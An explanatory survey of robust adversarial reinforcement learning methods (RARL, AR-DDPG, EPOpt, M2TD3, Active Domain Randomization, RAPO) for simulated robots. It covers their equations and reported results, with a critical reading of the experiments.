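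Pinto and colleagues train the adversary, although a fixed or random one would take less computation, because the protagonist could overfit to a fixed adversary and random pushes rarely produce a harmful combination. Suppose, for illustration, that a walker falls only if the pushes on both feet stay within a particular 60-degree arc for five steps in a row. Independent random pushes would do this about once in 60 million attempts, whereas an adversary that has learned the combination can repeat it in every episode. Pinto and colleagues compare this to hard-example mining, which concentrates an image detector's training on the examples it gets wrong.

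They also considered solving for the equilibrium at every update but rejected it because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of actions. Instead, RARL alternates between training the policy and training the adversary "until convergence". In practice, this means a fixed number of rounds, with no guarantee of convergence. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lists convergence trouble, even in simple linear problems, among RARL's known weaknesses.

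### The robots, the forces and the settings

Five of the robots appear in the first version of the RARL paper, and Pinto and colleagues added Ant in the published one.

| Robot | Numbers in the state | Protagonist controls | Adversary's forces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InvertedPendulum, a pole on a cart | 4 | Force on the cart | On the pendulum's center (2 numbers) |
| HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner | 17 | 6 joints | On the torso and both feet (6) |
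| Swimmer, three links in a thick fluid | 8 | 2 joints | On the swimmer's center (3) |
| Hopper, a single leg with a torso | 11 | 3 joints | On the foot (2) |
| Walker2D | 17 | 6 joints | On both feet (4) |
| Ant, four legs and a torso | 111 | 8 joints | On each foot (8) |

The designer picked these points by hand. Pinto and colleagues contrast applying forces at these points with sharing the protagonist's controls, which they liken to an instructor and a student fighting over a dual-control car. An adversary in a simulator can also do things the robot cannot. They suggest suddenly changing friction or mass, but their own experiments use only forces.

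Each player's policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units. For Walker2D, that is fewer than 6,000 weights per player, which is small by current standards. Pinto and colleagues trained for 100 iterations on InvertedPendulum and 500 on the other robots, and chose TRPO's parameters by grid search. Results vary a great deal between training runs, and they note that only a small fraction of Walker2D runs lead to stable walking, so they trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds.

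They don't report $N_\mu$, $N_\nu$, $N_{\text{traj}}$ or the force limits. Pinto's *Gym environments with adversarial disturbance agents* sets the maximum force with a separate command, and its pendulum example uses a value of 6. The missing $N_\mu$ affects the comparison with ordinary training, which ran for the same number of iterations. If an iteration means one full round and $N_\mu$ was above 1, the RARL protagonist received more updates than the ordinarily trained policy.

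### What RARL achieved

In the simplest test, the protagonist runs without the adversary in the simulator it trained in. For each method, Pinto and colleagues report the best policy, with one standard deviation.

| Robot | TRPO without perturbations | RARL | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0.0 | 1000 ± 0.0 | none |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |
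| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Walker2D | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |
| Ant | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 | +3.5% |

RARL was ahead on three robots, level on one and slightly behind on two. The standard deviations make the differences look more certain than they are, because each comes from a single selected policy. Another 50 seeds could produce a different winner on Hopper or Swimmer.

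Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL earned more reward on Swimmer and Hopper as well as on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and its Hopper runs also varied much less. These averages are compatible with the best-policy results if the adversary mainly makes bad runs rarer. Suppose 30 of 50 ordinary runs reach 3,600 and 20 get stuck at 1,000, for an average of 2,560. If 45 of 50 adversarial runs reach 3,590 and only 5 get stuck, the average rises to 3,331 although the best policy is slightly worse. The percentile plots are consistent with this explanation, with marked gains on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. An engineer who trains many policies and keeps the best one would notice little of this benefit in the undisturbed simulator.

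Pinto and colleagues then froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies kept more of their return than the ordinary ones, which Pinto and colleagues attribute to the protagonist's having trained against similar adversaries. The test closely resembles training, since the new adversary applies the same kind of force at the same points. It therefore rules out that the protagonist had only learned to counter the last adversary it trained against, but it is weak evidence of how the protagonist would handle other disturbances.

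The tests with altered physics go further, since mass and friction were fixed during training. The training masses were 4.89 for the pendulum, 6.36 for HalfCheetah's torso and 3.53 for the torsos of Hopper and Walker2D. Pinto and colleagues varied HalfCheetah's torso mass from about 3 to 8, and the pendulum's mass up to 250, about fifty times its training value. They left out Swimmer and Ant because mass makes little difference to either. Over these ranges, RARL's policies kept a higher return than the ordinary ones. The results appear only as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

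Results were similar for friction. When the coefficient moved away from its training value, the ordinary policies lost much of their return and RARL's lost less. Pinto and colleagues also varied mass and friction together, with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.65 for HalfCheetah and from 0.7 to 1.15 for Hopper. RARL scored higher on most combinations.

The forces that the adversaries learned help to explain why pushes prepared the protagonist for friction. When the Hopper's foot is on the ground, its adversary pushes against gravity, which reduces the grip. If the floor presses on the foot with a force $N$ and the friction coefficient is $c$, the foot holds against sideways forces up to $cN$. An upward push of $F$ lowers this limit to

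$$c\,(N-F)=c\left(1-\frac{F}{N}\right)N$$

An upward push of a fifth of $N$ reduces grip as much as lowering the floor's friction by a fifth. The Hopper had therefore trained in conditions close to a slippery floor before the friction test. While the foot is in the air, the adversary pushes sideways to hold the robot back. On the pendulum, it increases the tilt if the cart is still. If the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, it pushes the pole in the direction of travel. A push the other way would do less harm, because the protagonist could slow the cart to steady the pole.

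The only baseline in all of these tests is TRPO without perturbations. Pinto and colleagues did not train a policy against random pushes of the same size, or with domain randomization over mass and friction. Their results support training with a learned adversary over training with no disturbance, but they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the adversary's learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021) later included agents trained with plain noise alongside agents trained with an adversary.

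### AR-DDPG: one critic for both players

*Deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG) avoids the waste of discarding every batch of episodes by storing past steps in a *replay buffer* and learning from them many times. It can do this because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. DDPG trains an *actor*, which outputs one action for each state, and a *critic*, which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. It adjusts the actor in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. Tessler and colleagues added an adversary network to DDPG and called the result *action-robust* DDPG, or AR-DDPG.

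The protagonist is the actor, and it shares its critic with the adversary. One critic is enough because both players work through the action channel, and only one action reaches the simulator at each step. The buffer stores that action, including exploration noise, but not which player chose it. In RARL, one player sets torques and the other sets forces on the body, so a shared critic would need both as inputs.

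The critic estimates the return of the protagonist's policy $\mu$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$ acting together. After a stored step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the critic's target in a PR-MDP, where the adversary takes over on a fraction $\alpha$ of the steps, is

$$r+\gamma\left[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\mu(s'))+\alpha\,Q(s',\nu(s'))\right]$$

In an NR-MDP, where the robot executes a weighted average of the two actions, it is

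$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\,(1-\alpha)\mu(s')+\alpha\nu(s')\big)$$

Suppose $r=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, and the critic values the protagonist's next action at 100 and the adversary's at 20. The PR-MDP target is $1+0.99\times(0.9\times 100+0.1\times 20)$, or about 92, where ordinary DDPG would use 100. The NR-MDP target depends on the critic's value for the blended action, which may be above or below 92. As in ordinary DDPG, the targets come from slowly updated copies of the networks, because a target that changed sharply with every update would be hard to learn.

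Both players then follow the critic's slope, the protagonist uphill and the adversary downhill. With weights $\theta$ for the protagonist and $\phi$ for the adversary, the two gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta J=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a Q(s,a)\right]$$

$$\nabla_\phi J=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi\,\nu_\phi(s)\ \nabla_a Q(s,a)\right]$$

Each player's gradient is the product of how the action changes with the player's weights and how $Q$ changes with the action. In a PR-MDP, each player uses the slope of $Q$ at its own action, while in an NR-MDP both use the slope at the blended action, one to raise $Q$ and the other to lower it.

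The factors $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ work like learning rates. At $\alpha=0.1$, equal slopes move the protagonist nine times as far as the adversary. (Optimizers that rescale gradients, such as the widely used Adam, cancel most of this difference.)

Tessler and colleagues found it hard to tell when the protagonist's network has reached its best response, so they use a fixed schedule of $N$ protagonist updates followed by one adversary update. At $N=10$ and $\alpha=0.1$, plain gradient steps would move the protagonist about 90 times as far in total as the adversary in each cycle, if the slopes stayed equal.

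### What the parameter sweep found

Tessler and colleagues tuned these settings on Hopper. They tried $\alpha$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and $N$ at 2, 5, 10 and 20. They also compared three exploration methods: no added noise, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise (random disturbances of the action that drift smoothly over time) and parameter-space noise, which perturbs the network's weights. They trained each configuration with five seeds, then ran each final policy for 100 episodes without an adversary, over a range of masses not used in training. The baseline was ordinary DDPG with parameter-space noise, the best non-robust version they found.

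For the PR-MDP, return peaked when $\alpha$ was between 0.1 and 0.15 and fell off on either side. Tessler and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.1$, the cautious end of that range, with ten protagonist updates per adversary update and parameter-space noise. Some configurations with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise scored higher, but the team preferred the steadier option because it seemed more likely to work on other robots.

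The NR-MDP often did about as well, but slight changes in the settings could change the return radically, with no clear pattern. Tessler and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.1$ with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise and a ratio of one to one, although the listed values of $N$ start at 2. They don't establish what causes the sensitivity. One possible cause is that the best policy in an NR-MDP may have to randomize, which a DDPG actor can't do.

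The sweep scored policies on altered masses, so the Hopper results are not a clean test of robustness to mass. The experiments on the other simulated robots are more informative because Tessler and colleagues reused the settings without retuning them. They tested these policies with altered masses and with random actions that replaced the policy's own with some probability. On most robots, both versions beat ordinary DDPG with and without disturbances, but neither was consistently better than the other. The random replacements resemble the takeovers in PR-MDP training, except that the actions are random rather than adversarial, so the mass tests are harder for that version.

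On InvertedPendulum, the PR-MDP version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit every robot, and that an adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ may be too strong for balancing a pole. The second explanation is plausible. If the adversary takes over each step with probability 0.1, the chance of at least three takeovers in a row during a 1,000-step episode is about 59 per cent, and a four-legged robot can recover from three bad commands more easily than a pole on a cart can. RARL did not have this problem with the pendulum, but its adversary applied a limited force and never took over the controls.

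Another experiment reversed the schedule, with many adversary updates for each protagonist update. In theory, this makes no difference in a PR-MDP, because the convergence proof still holds when the players swap roles, but it can lower performance in an NR-MDP. The better-trained adversary lowered performance, contrary to the prediction for the PR-MDP. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations. The total number of training steps stayed the same, so the protagonist received fewer updates (a tenth as many if a 10:1 ratio becomes 1:10). Or the strong adversary may have made the pair converge faster to a solution that was poor for the protagonist. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because that would require giving the protagonist its full number of updates under both schedules.

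### Why return can rise without any disturbance

Both methods sometimes raised nominal performance, the return in the unperturbed training environment, even though a max-min policy gives up some of that return for safety, like the robot that avoids the ledge. No robust policy can beat the best possible policy for the nominal environment, so a gain means that ordinary training had not found that policy and that the adversary helped the search. The gain could therefore shrink or disappear as ordinary training methods improve.

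The adversary might help by forcing the protagonist to explore. A hopper that earns a small reward for staying upright can get stuck standing still, since its first attempts at hopping end in falls. An adversary that pushes its foot makes standing still less rewarding and takes the robot into states that its own small random variations would rarely reach. In the sweep on Hopper, the PR-MDP version without exploration noise beat the DDPG baseline with it. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the adversary supplies enough exploration by itself. However, that comparison used altered masses, so it doesn't separate the effect of exploration from that of robustness.

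The adversary might also act as a *regularizer*, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. A learned critic has errors, and an actor that follows the critic's gradient tends to find them. Suppose that actions run from −1 to 1 and that the critic wrongly shows a spike in value only 0.1 wide. An actor trained without an adversary settles on the spike. In an NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can move the executed action anywhere within an interval 0.2 wide, so it can always push the action off the spike. The same push lowers the value only slightly on a broad hill, so the protagonist does better to settle there.

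To separate the two explanations, Tessler and colleagues removed the adversary from data collection but kept the updates the same. The replay buffer then held only the protagonist's own actions and their results. If exploration alone explained the gains, they should have disappeared. For the NR-MDP they mostly remained, and having the adversary act added only a small increase in stability, which points to regularization. For the PR-MDP the gains required both the adversary's actions in the data and the robust updates.

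The PR-MDP result could also come from errors in the critic's value estimates, which have little to do with discovering better behavior. The critic's target in a PR-MDP includes the value of the adversary's action. If the adversary never acts, the buffer may contain nothing like that action, and the critic must extrapolate. With actions between −1 and 1, the adversary's action can differ from the protagonist's by as much as 2. In an NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$, the executed action differs from the protagonist's by at most 0.2, so ordinary exploration noise can cover much of the gap. Adding some of the adversary's actions to the buffer, while still exposing the protagonist to few of their consequences, would help test this explanation.

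RARL has no comparable experiment. TRPO doesn't follow a critic's gradient as DDPG does, so the spike explanation doesn't directly apply. The higher averages over 50 seeds are consistent with the idea that pushes help some runs escape poor solutions, but extra protagonist updates could produce part of the same gain.

### Choices to settle before a run

1. *How often each player learns.* Ten protagonist updates per adversary update is a reasonable start for a PR-MDP, given the sweep on Hopper, but other tasks may need another ratio. The adversary may also have to start late. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the protagonist at first acts alone, because an adversary that was present from the start kept it from earning any reward. After that the players take turns at the controls, $m$ steps for the protagonist and $n$ for the adversary. That ratio sets how much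 of each episode the adversary controls, so it is part of the adversary's strength and separate from the ratio of updates.

2. *Where to clip the actions.* Each player's action needs its own limit before the two combine. A TRPO policy can output any number, however large. Suppose the motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the protagonist outputs 3 against the adversary's −1. The weighted sum is $0.9\times 3-0.1=2.6$, which the simulator caps at 1, and the adversary has had no effect. If the code clips the protagonist's output to 1 first, the robot executes 0.8. Without the first clip, the protagonist can learn to drown out the adversary with oversized commands. For forces on the body the limits also have different units, and Pinto keeps the two actions in separate fields. An off-policy method should store the action after clipping, or the critic will learn values for commands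 that the robot never executed.

3. *What each player observes.* In RARL both players see the full state, and neither sees the other's current move. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* gives each player an observation of its own. The adversary never leaves the simulator, so it can use quantities that no sensor on the robot measures, such as the exact friction under each foot. The protagonist's inputs have to be ones that the real robot can supply. If they include the adversary's current push, the policy will learn to rely on a signal that disappears on the day it leaves the simulator.

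## Letting the adversary choose the physical parameters

The adversaries in RARL and AR-DDPG act throughout the episode. An adversary can instead act once, before the episode starts, by choosing the mass, friction and other simulator constants, which then stay fixed until the episode ends. This adversary doesn't need a network that reacts to the state, because its whole strategy is a short list of numbers. Domain randomization draws the same numbers at random, and the methods in this family differ from it mainly by shifting the draws towards constants that give the protagonist trouble.

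### EPOpt: learning only from the worst episodes

The simplest way to shift the draws is to keep drawing at random and discard the easy episodes. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) maximizes the conditional value at risk of the return over random models, so only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the models counts. In each iteration, EPOpt draws 240 models, runs one episode of up to 1,000 steps in each, and passes only the fraction $\alpha$ of episodes with the lowest returns to TRPO. At $\alpha=0.1$, the policy learns from 24 episodes and EPOpt discards the other 216. Since each model gets only one episode, some of the 24 will come from easy models with an unlucky start.

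Starting with a small $\alpha$ made learning unstable, because bad episodes mostly teach the policy what to avoid and it had not yet had good episodes to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues use all the episodes for the first 100 iterations and only the worst ones for the next 100. They also found that TRPO needs a good *baseline*, an estimate of the expected return at each point in the episode, which it uses to evaluate actions. Without one, returns dropped very quickly after the switch to the worst episodes.

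Their main test used a simulated hopper with four uncertain constants: torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and armature (added inertia at the joints). Torso mass, for example, followed a bell curve centered on 6 and cut off at 3 and 9. They then scored the policies on a grid of models.

| Episodes used for training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model with average constants | 1710 | 414 | 1323 |
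| Random models, all episodes | 3224 | 1354 | 3461 |
| Random models, worst half | 3122 | 1196 | 3430 |
| Random models, worst fifth | 3097 | 1833 | 3362 |
| Random models, worst tenth | 3063 | 2848 | 3286 |
| Random models, worst twentieth | 2889 | 2633 | 2939 |

Most of the gain in the mean comes from simply varying the models. Training on only the worst tenth of episodes then lowers the mean by 5 per cent but more than doubles the 10th percentile, which is worthwhile if falls are a concern. Using only the worst twentieth makes both figures worse, perhaps because it leaves just 12 episodes for each update.

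In another test, every training model had a torso mass of 6, while the other three constants varied. The resulting policy still worked across a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared it only with a policy trained on a single model, so varying the other constants may be enough to explain the result, even without the selection of bad episodes.

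### M2TD3: gradient steps towards the worst constants

Random draws are inefficient when the policy fails only in a small part of the parameter range. Suppose three constants vary, and the policy fails only when each is in the worst tenth of its range. A uniform draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in that region, so a batch of 240 draws misses it about 79 per cent of the time.

M2TD3 searches for the corner instead. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, state the max-min objective directly, with the list of constants $\omega$ ranging over a set $\Omega$ that the designer supplies. Their critic takes the constants as an extra input and estimates $Q(s,a,\omega)$. A physics simulator often can't report how the return would change with a slightly heavier torso, but a neural network can.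 Over a batch of $M$ stored states, the critic's estimate for a policy $\mu_\theta$ under constants $\hat\omega$ is

$$J(\theta,\hat\omega)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}Q\big(s_i,\mu_\theta(s_i),\hat\omega\big)$$

and the two updates, with step sizes $\lambda_\theta$ and $\lambda_\omega$, are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\lambda_\theta\nabla_\theta J,\qquad \hat\omega\leftarrow\hat\omega-\lambda_\omega\nabla_{\hat\omega}J$$

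AR-DDPG uses a critic's slope in the same way, except that its downhill steps change an adversary network. Only M2TD3's critic sees $\omega$. The protagonist doesn't, so it can run on a robot that has no means of measuring its own mass. (The "TD3" in the name is a refinement of DDPG that trains two critics and trusts the lower estimate.)

Gradient descent can settle on a value of $\hat\omega$ that is not the worst case. If a pole is hard to balance both when it is very light and when it is very heavy, $\hat\omega$ may move to the heavy end and stay there while the protagonist gets worse at handling light poles. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates for $\hat\omega$. At each update, the protagonist trains against the candidate that is currently the worst, and only that candidate moves. A new random draw replaces any candidate that comes too close to another or is seldom the worst. On a pendulum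 with uncertain pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. With five candidates but no replacement of those that were seldom the worst, it was 541. The standard errors are around 100, so the difference between five and ten may be chance.

Training episodes draw their constants from the whole range at first, and later from gradually narrowing bell curves around the candidates. The early variety is necessary because the critic can't locate the worst constants in a region where it has no training data.

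Tanabe and colleagues ran experiments on 19 tasks with six simulated robots, using ten training runs per task and up to three uncertain constants. They scored each policy at ten values of each constant, which gave up to 1,000 combinations. Compared with domain randomization, M2TD3 had a better worst case on 13 of the 19 tasks but a worse average on 13.

| Robot and number of uncertain constants | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, domain randomization | Average, M2TD3 | Average, domain randomization |
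| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InvertedPendulum, 1 | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Ant, 2 | 4130 | 1640 | 5440 | 6320 |
| Walker2D, 3 | 1940 | 1320 | 4270 | 4480 |
| HalfCheetah, 1 | 3140 | 3190 | 3890 | 5930 |
| HalfCheetah, 1, narrower range | 5270 | 6760 | 6000 | 8110 |

In the last row, M2TD3 loses on the worst case. A method that fully solved the max-min problem could not lose there, so M2TD3's training must have stopped short of the best policy, as Tanabe and colleagues also conclude. When the return hardly varies over the range, raising the average also raises the minimum, and the average is easier to optimize. Domain randomization is therefore sensible to try first for narrow ranges. All the test values lay inside the training range, so these scores measure how well each method solved its own problem, but not how it would perform beyond that range.

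The experiments included a version of RARL whose adversary picks physical constants. Even its average score was below zero on every Ant and HalfCheetah task. Tanabe and colleagues had replaced TRPO with DDPG for this comparison, and the critic had no access to the constants, so the scores are weak evidence about RARL as Pinto and colleagues trained it.

Zouitine and colleagues described M2TD3 as free to change the constants at every step, but in the algorithm that Tanabe and colleagues published, the constants stay fixed for the whole episode. If Zouitine and colleagues ran the published algorithm, the gains they got from limiting change can't come from preventing rapid changes. M3DDPG, a two-player method that assumes the worst constants afresh at every step, provides better evidence on rapid changes. Tanabe and colleagues compared it with a version of their own method also built on DDPG.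 Their method had the better worst case on 17 of the 19 tasks, which they attribute to M3DDPG being too cautious.

### Active Domain Randomization: sampling where behavior changes

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, train a sampler to find constants under which the protagonist behaves differently from normal. The protagonist runs once in a reference simulator and once in a simulator with proposed constants. A *discriminator*, a network trained to tell the two kinds of episode apart, then scores the second episode $\tau$, and the sampler receives the reward

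$$r_D=\log D(\text{randomized}\mid\tau)$$

The reward is −0.11 if the discriminator assigns a 90 per cent probability to the episode having come from the altered simulator, and −0.69 if it assigns 50 per cent. As the protagonist masters a region of the parameter space, its episodes there become more like the reference ones, so the sampler moves to other regions.

The sampler consists of several small policies, called particles, that propose constants side by side. The update for the weights $\phi_i$ of one particle is

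$$\phi_i\leftarrow\phi_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[k(\phi_j,\phi_i)\,\nabla_{\phi_j}J(\phi_j)+c\,\nabla_{\phi_j}k(\phi_j,\phi_i)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of particles, $\lambda$ a step size, $J$ the expected reward and $k$ a measure of how similar two particles are. The first term moves particles towards proposals that earned reward. The second, with strength $c$, pushes similar particles apart, which serves the same purpose as M2TD3's replacement of candidates that come too close.

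In the clearest test, a simulated spacecraft had to land with an engine strength between 8 and 20, where 13 is normal and weaker engines make the task harder. Sampling uniformly over the range produced a policy that failed with weak engines. Training only on strengths from 8 to 11, a range that Mehta and colleagues picked by hand, worked much better, and the learned sampler did nearly as well without being given that range. The sampler chose strengths almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, favored strong engines until about step 800,000, and then favored weak ones.

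The period of sampling strong engines fits the objective, because a powerful engine may change how a lander flies without making it land any worse. The sampler's reward also has no term for the protagonist's return. If the policy crashes in the same way in both simulators, the discriminator cannot distinguish the trajectories and the sampler receives little reward. Active Domain Randomization is therefore a method for ordering the training environments and does not claim a worst-case guarantee.

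The learned sampler did help outside the training range. In one task, an arm pushes a puck to a target. Only a quarter of the training settings let the puck slide after contact, while the test settings made it slide further. The learned sampler beat uniform sampling in all but one test region. In another task, Mehta and colleagues varied eight constants, the gains and torque limits of a four-jointed arm, and tested with motors so weak that the arm could drop and fail to lift itself again. The learned sampler again did better, and its results varied less between runs. Each point in their plots is based on five trained policies with five resets each.

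### RAPO: smooth weights over an ensemble

EPOpt has a hard cutoff, so with 240 episodes and $\alpha=0.1$ the 24th worst counts fully and the 25th not at all. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, replace the cutoff with smooth weights and add a second adversary that works on single steps. Their method, RAPO, starts from an ensemble of $K$ simulator models with different constants. If model $k$ has an initial weight $\rho_k$ and a score $h_k$ that is low when the protagonist does badly, its new weight is

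$$w_k=\frac{\rho_k\,e^{-h_k/T}}{\sum_j \rho_j\,e^{-h_j/T}}$$

These are *Boltzmann weights*, named after the physics formula for the share of particles at each energy, and $T$ is the *temperature*. (Kim and Sreenath write the formula with $\beta=1/T$.) Suppose three models start with equal weights and the protagonist's returns in them are 100, 80 and 40.

| Temperature | Weight of the 100 model | Weight of the 80 model | Weight of the 40 model | Weighted return |
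| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40 |
| 20 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% | 47.1 |
| 100 | 24.7% | 30.2% | 45.1% | 66.9 |
| Very high | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 73.3 |

At $T=20$ the protagonist trains almost entirely on the hardest model, and at $T=100$ the objective is much closer to the plain average. The weights depend only on how large $T$ is relative to the differences in return. If the returns were 1,000, 800 and 400, a temperature of 20 would give the hardest model practically all the weight.

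For that reason RAPO's designer sets a limit $\kappa$ on how far the weights may move, and a search finds the $T$ that reaches it. The measure is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_k w_k\log\frac{w_k}{\rho_k}$$

which is 0 if nothing has moved. In the example it is 0.03 at $T=100$, 0.57 at $T=20$ and at most $\log 3$, or about 1.10. A fixed $\kappa$ has a side effect late in training. If the three returns even out to 100, 99 and 98, a limit of 0.57 still gives the lowest model about 83 per cent of the weight, although the differences may be noise. Kim and Sreenath smooth the scores with moving averages, which should reduce this problem.

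To get the scores, RAPO takes states and actions from the protagonist's ordinary episodes, advances every model by one step, and averages the critic's values of the resulting states. This takes less compute than running whole episodes, but one step with a heavy torso looks much like one step with a normal torso, and most of the harm builds up over many steps.

#### The worst case at a single step

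The second adversary changes the probabilities of the next state. For each state and action it may pick any distribution $p$ whose KL divergence from the training simulator's own distribution $\hat p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, which makes this a rectangular uncertainty set. No program can try every such $p$. Convex duality, however, turns the search into one over a single number:

$$\min_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|\hat p)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{p}[V]\;=\;\max_{T>0}\left\{-T\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[e^{-V/T}\right]-\varepsilon T\right\}$$

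Here $V$ is the value of the next state. Let 100, 80 and 40 now be the values of three equally likely next states, and let $\varepsilon=0.574$, the unrounded divergence at $T=20$ above. The expression in braces is 45.0 at $T=10$, 47.1 at $T=20$ and 12.7 at $T=100$. Its maximum is 47.1, which equals the weighted return at $T=20$ in the table. The worst distribution again consists of Boltzmann weights, and the best $T$ is the one at which their divergence equals the budget $\varepsilon$.

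As with a chi-square bound, this adversary would have nothing to reweight in a simulator without randomness. RAPO therefore draws several next states from the ensemble, using the model weights $w$ as probabilities. This links the two adversaries, and Kim and Sreenath show that $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ can be understood as shares of one overall budget.

They argue that methods which sample dynamics leave gaps between the samples, and that their dual form guarantees robustness beyond the sampled models. That claim goes too far, because under a finite KL budget the adversary can't give any probability to a next state that no model in the ensemble produces. If every model's friction lies between 0.8 and 1.2 times the normal value, the adversary can't produce the slide that half the normal friction would cause, however large its finite budget. Testing is needed to find out whether the protagonist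 copes with that slide.

#### The network that predicts the temperature

The best $T$ differs from one state and action to the next, and solving for it each time is slow. RAPO therefore trains an adversarial network, AdvNet, that takes the state (and optionally the action) and predicts $1/T$. With $m$ sampled next states $s'_j$, the critic learns from the target

$$y=r+\gamma\left(-T\log\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{-V(s'_j)/T}-\varepsilon T\right)$$

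and PPO updates the protagonist. For the three next states above, with $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the target is 47.6, where ordinary training would use 73.6. Small prediction errors do little damage, because the expression is flat at its maximum and an error of size $\delta$ in $1/T$ changes the target only in proportion to $\delta^2$.

It is less clear how much the network contributes. Its training loss rewards it for lowering $y$ and penalizes it if the divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$, whereas the dual requires the temperature that maximizes the expression. The first part of the loss, on its own, would push the network away from that temperature. The published procedure also corrects each prediction with a numerical search, which seems to be mainly responsible for finding the right temperature.

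RAPO's published algorithm changes the values the protagonist learns from, but it runs complete episodes only in the nominal simulator. In EPOpt and M2TD3, the protagonist practices a whole episode in one of the altered models.

#### Tests outside the training range

Kim and Sreenath scaled the mass, inertia, friction and motor torque of Walker2D one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, with 0.8 to 1.2 as the training range. They ran five seeds and compared RAPO with plain PPO, PPO with domain randomization, RARL and EPOpt. Inside the training range, RAPO stayed close to PPO. Outside it, PPO's returns collapsed, domain randomization only slowed the decline, and RAPO kept the highest returns. The pattern was similar on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with smaller gaps on Ant. The paper reports these results as curves, without exact figures. Friction above the normal value didn't affect any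 method, so that half of the sweep doesn't test robustness. All methods got the same number of episodes, but RAPO used additional simulator steps to advance the ensemble.

A simulated 0.28 kg quadrotor carried a load on a flexible cable and had to move the load along a set path. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load (nearly twice the quadrotor's weight), a 1 m cable, and random forces and torques drawn from ranges twice as large as in training.

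| Method | Crashes outside training range | Tracking error outside (cm) | Tracking error inside (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The tracking errors include only episodes without a crash. This favors the methods that crashed often, so RAPO's lead in tracking is, if anything, understated. The crash rates are weaker evidence. Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 episodes, but neither 12 nor 16 per cent of 20 is a whole number. Zero crashes in 20 episodes would also be consistent with a true crash rate of up to 14 per cent, which is no better than domain randomization's figure.

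Removing either the reweighting or AdvNet made RAPO less robust on all four walking robots, and removing both caused the steepest drop. The version without AdvNet still had a step-level adversary, but it found the temperature with a numerical search cut off after a few iterations, so the comparison shows how much a crude search hurts robustness and can't isolate the value of the second adversary. The ensemble doesn't need to be large. On Walker2D, the normalized return rose from 0.65 with four models to 0.73 with 16 and 0.75 with 32, and on the other robots 16 models did about as well as 32.

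### Realistic disturbances, from a list the designer writes

The main argument for these methods is that their disturbances are physically possible. A robot with a heavier torso could exist and would obey the laws of mechanics throughout the episode, unlike a robot that an adversary shifts sideways without any force. The protagonist therefore wastes no training on impossible motion. RAPO keeps this advantage only in part, because its step-level adversary may favor a heavy robot at one step and a light one at the next. M2TD3 also produces a short list of the worst constants it found, which an engineer can easily check on a real machine.

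However, the designer has to name the constants and their ranges in advance. An adversary that sets mass and friction can't produce wind, as the point-mass example showed. Ranges that are too wide can also include impossible tasks. According to Mehta and colleagues, the simulated spacecraft can't land at all with an engine strength below 7.5. If the range ran from 7 to 20, impossible landings would make up about 4 per cent of uniform draws but more than a third of the worst tenth that EPOpt trains on. M2TD3 would do worse, since its search would move toward the impossible cases and the protagonist would learn nothing from them.

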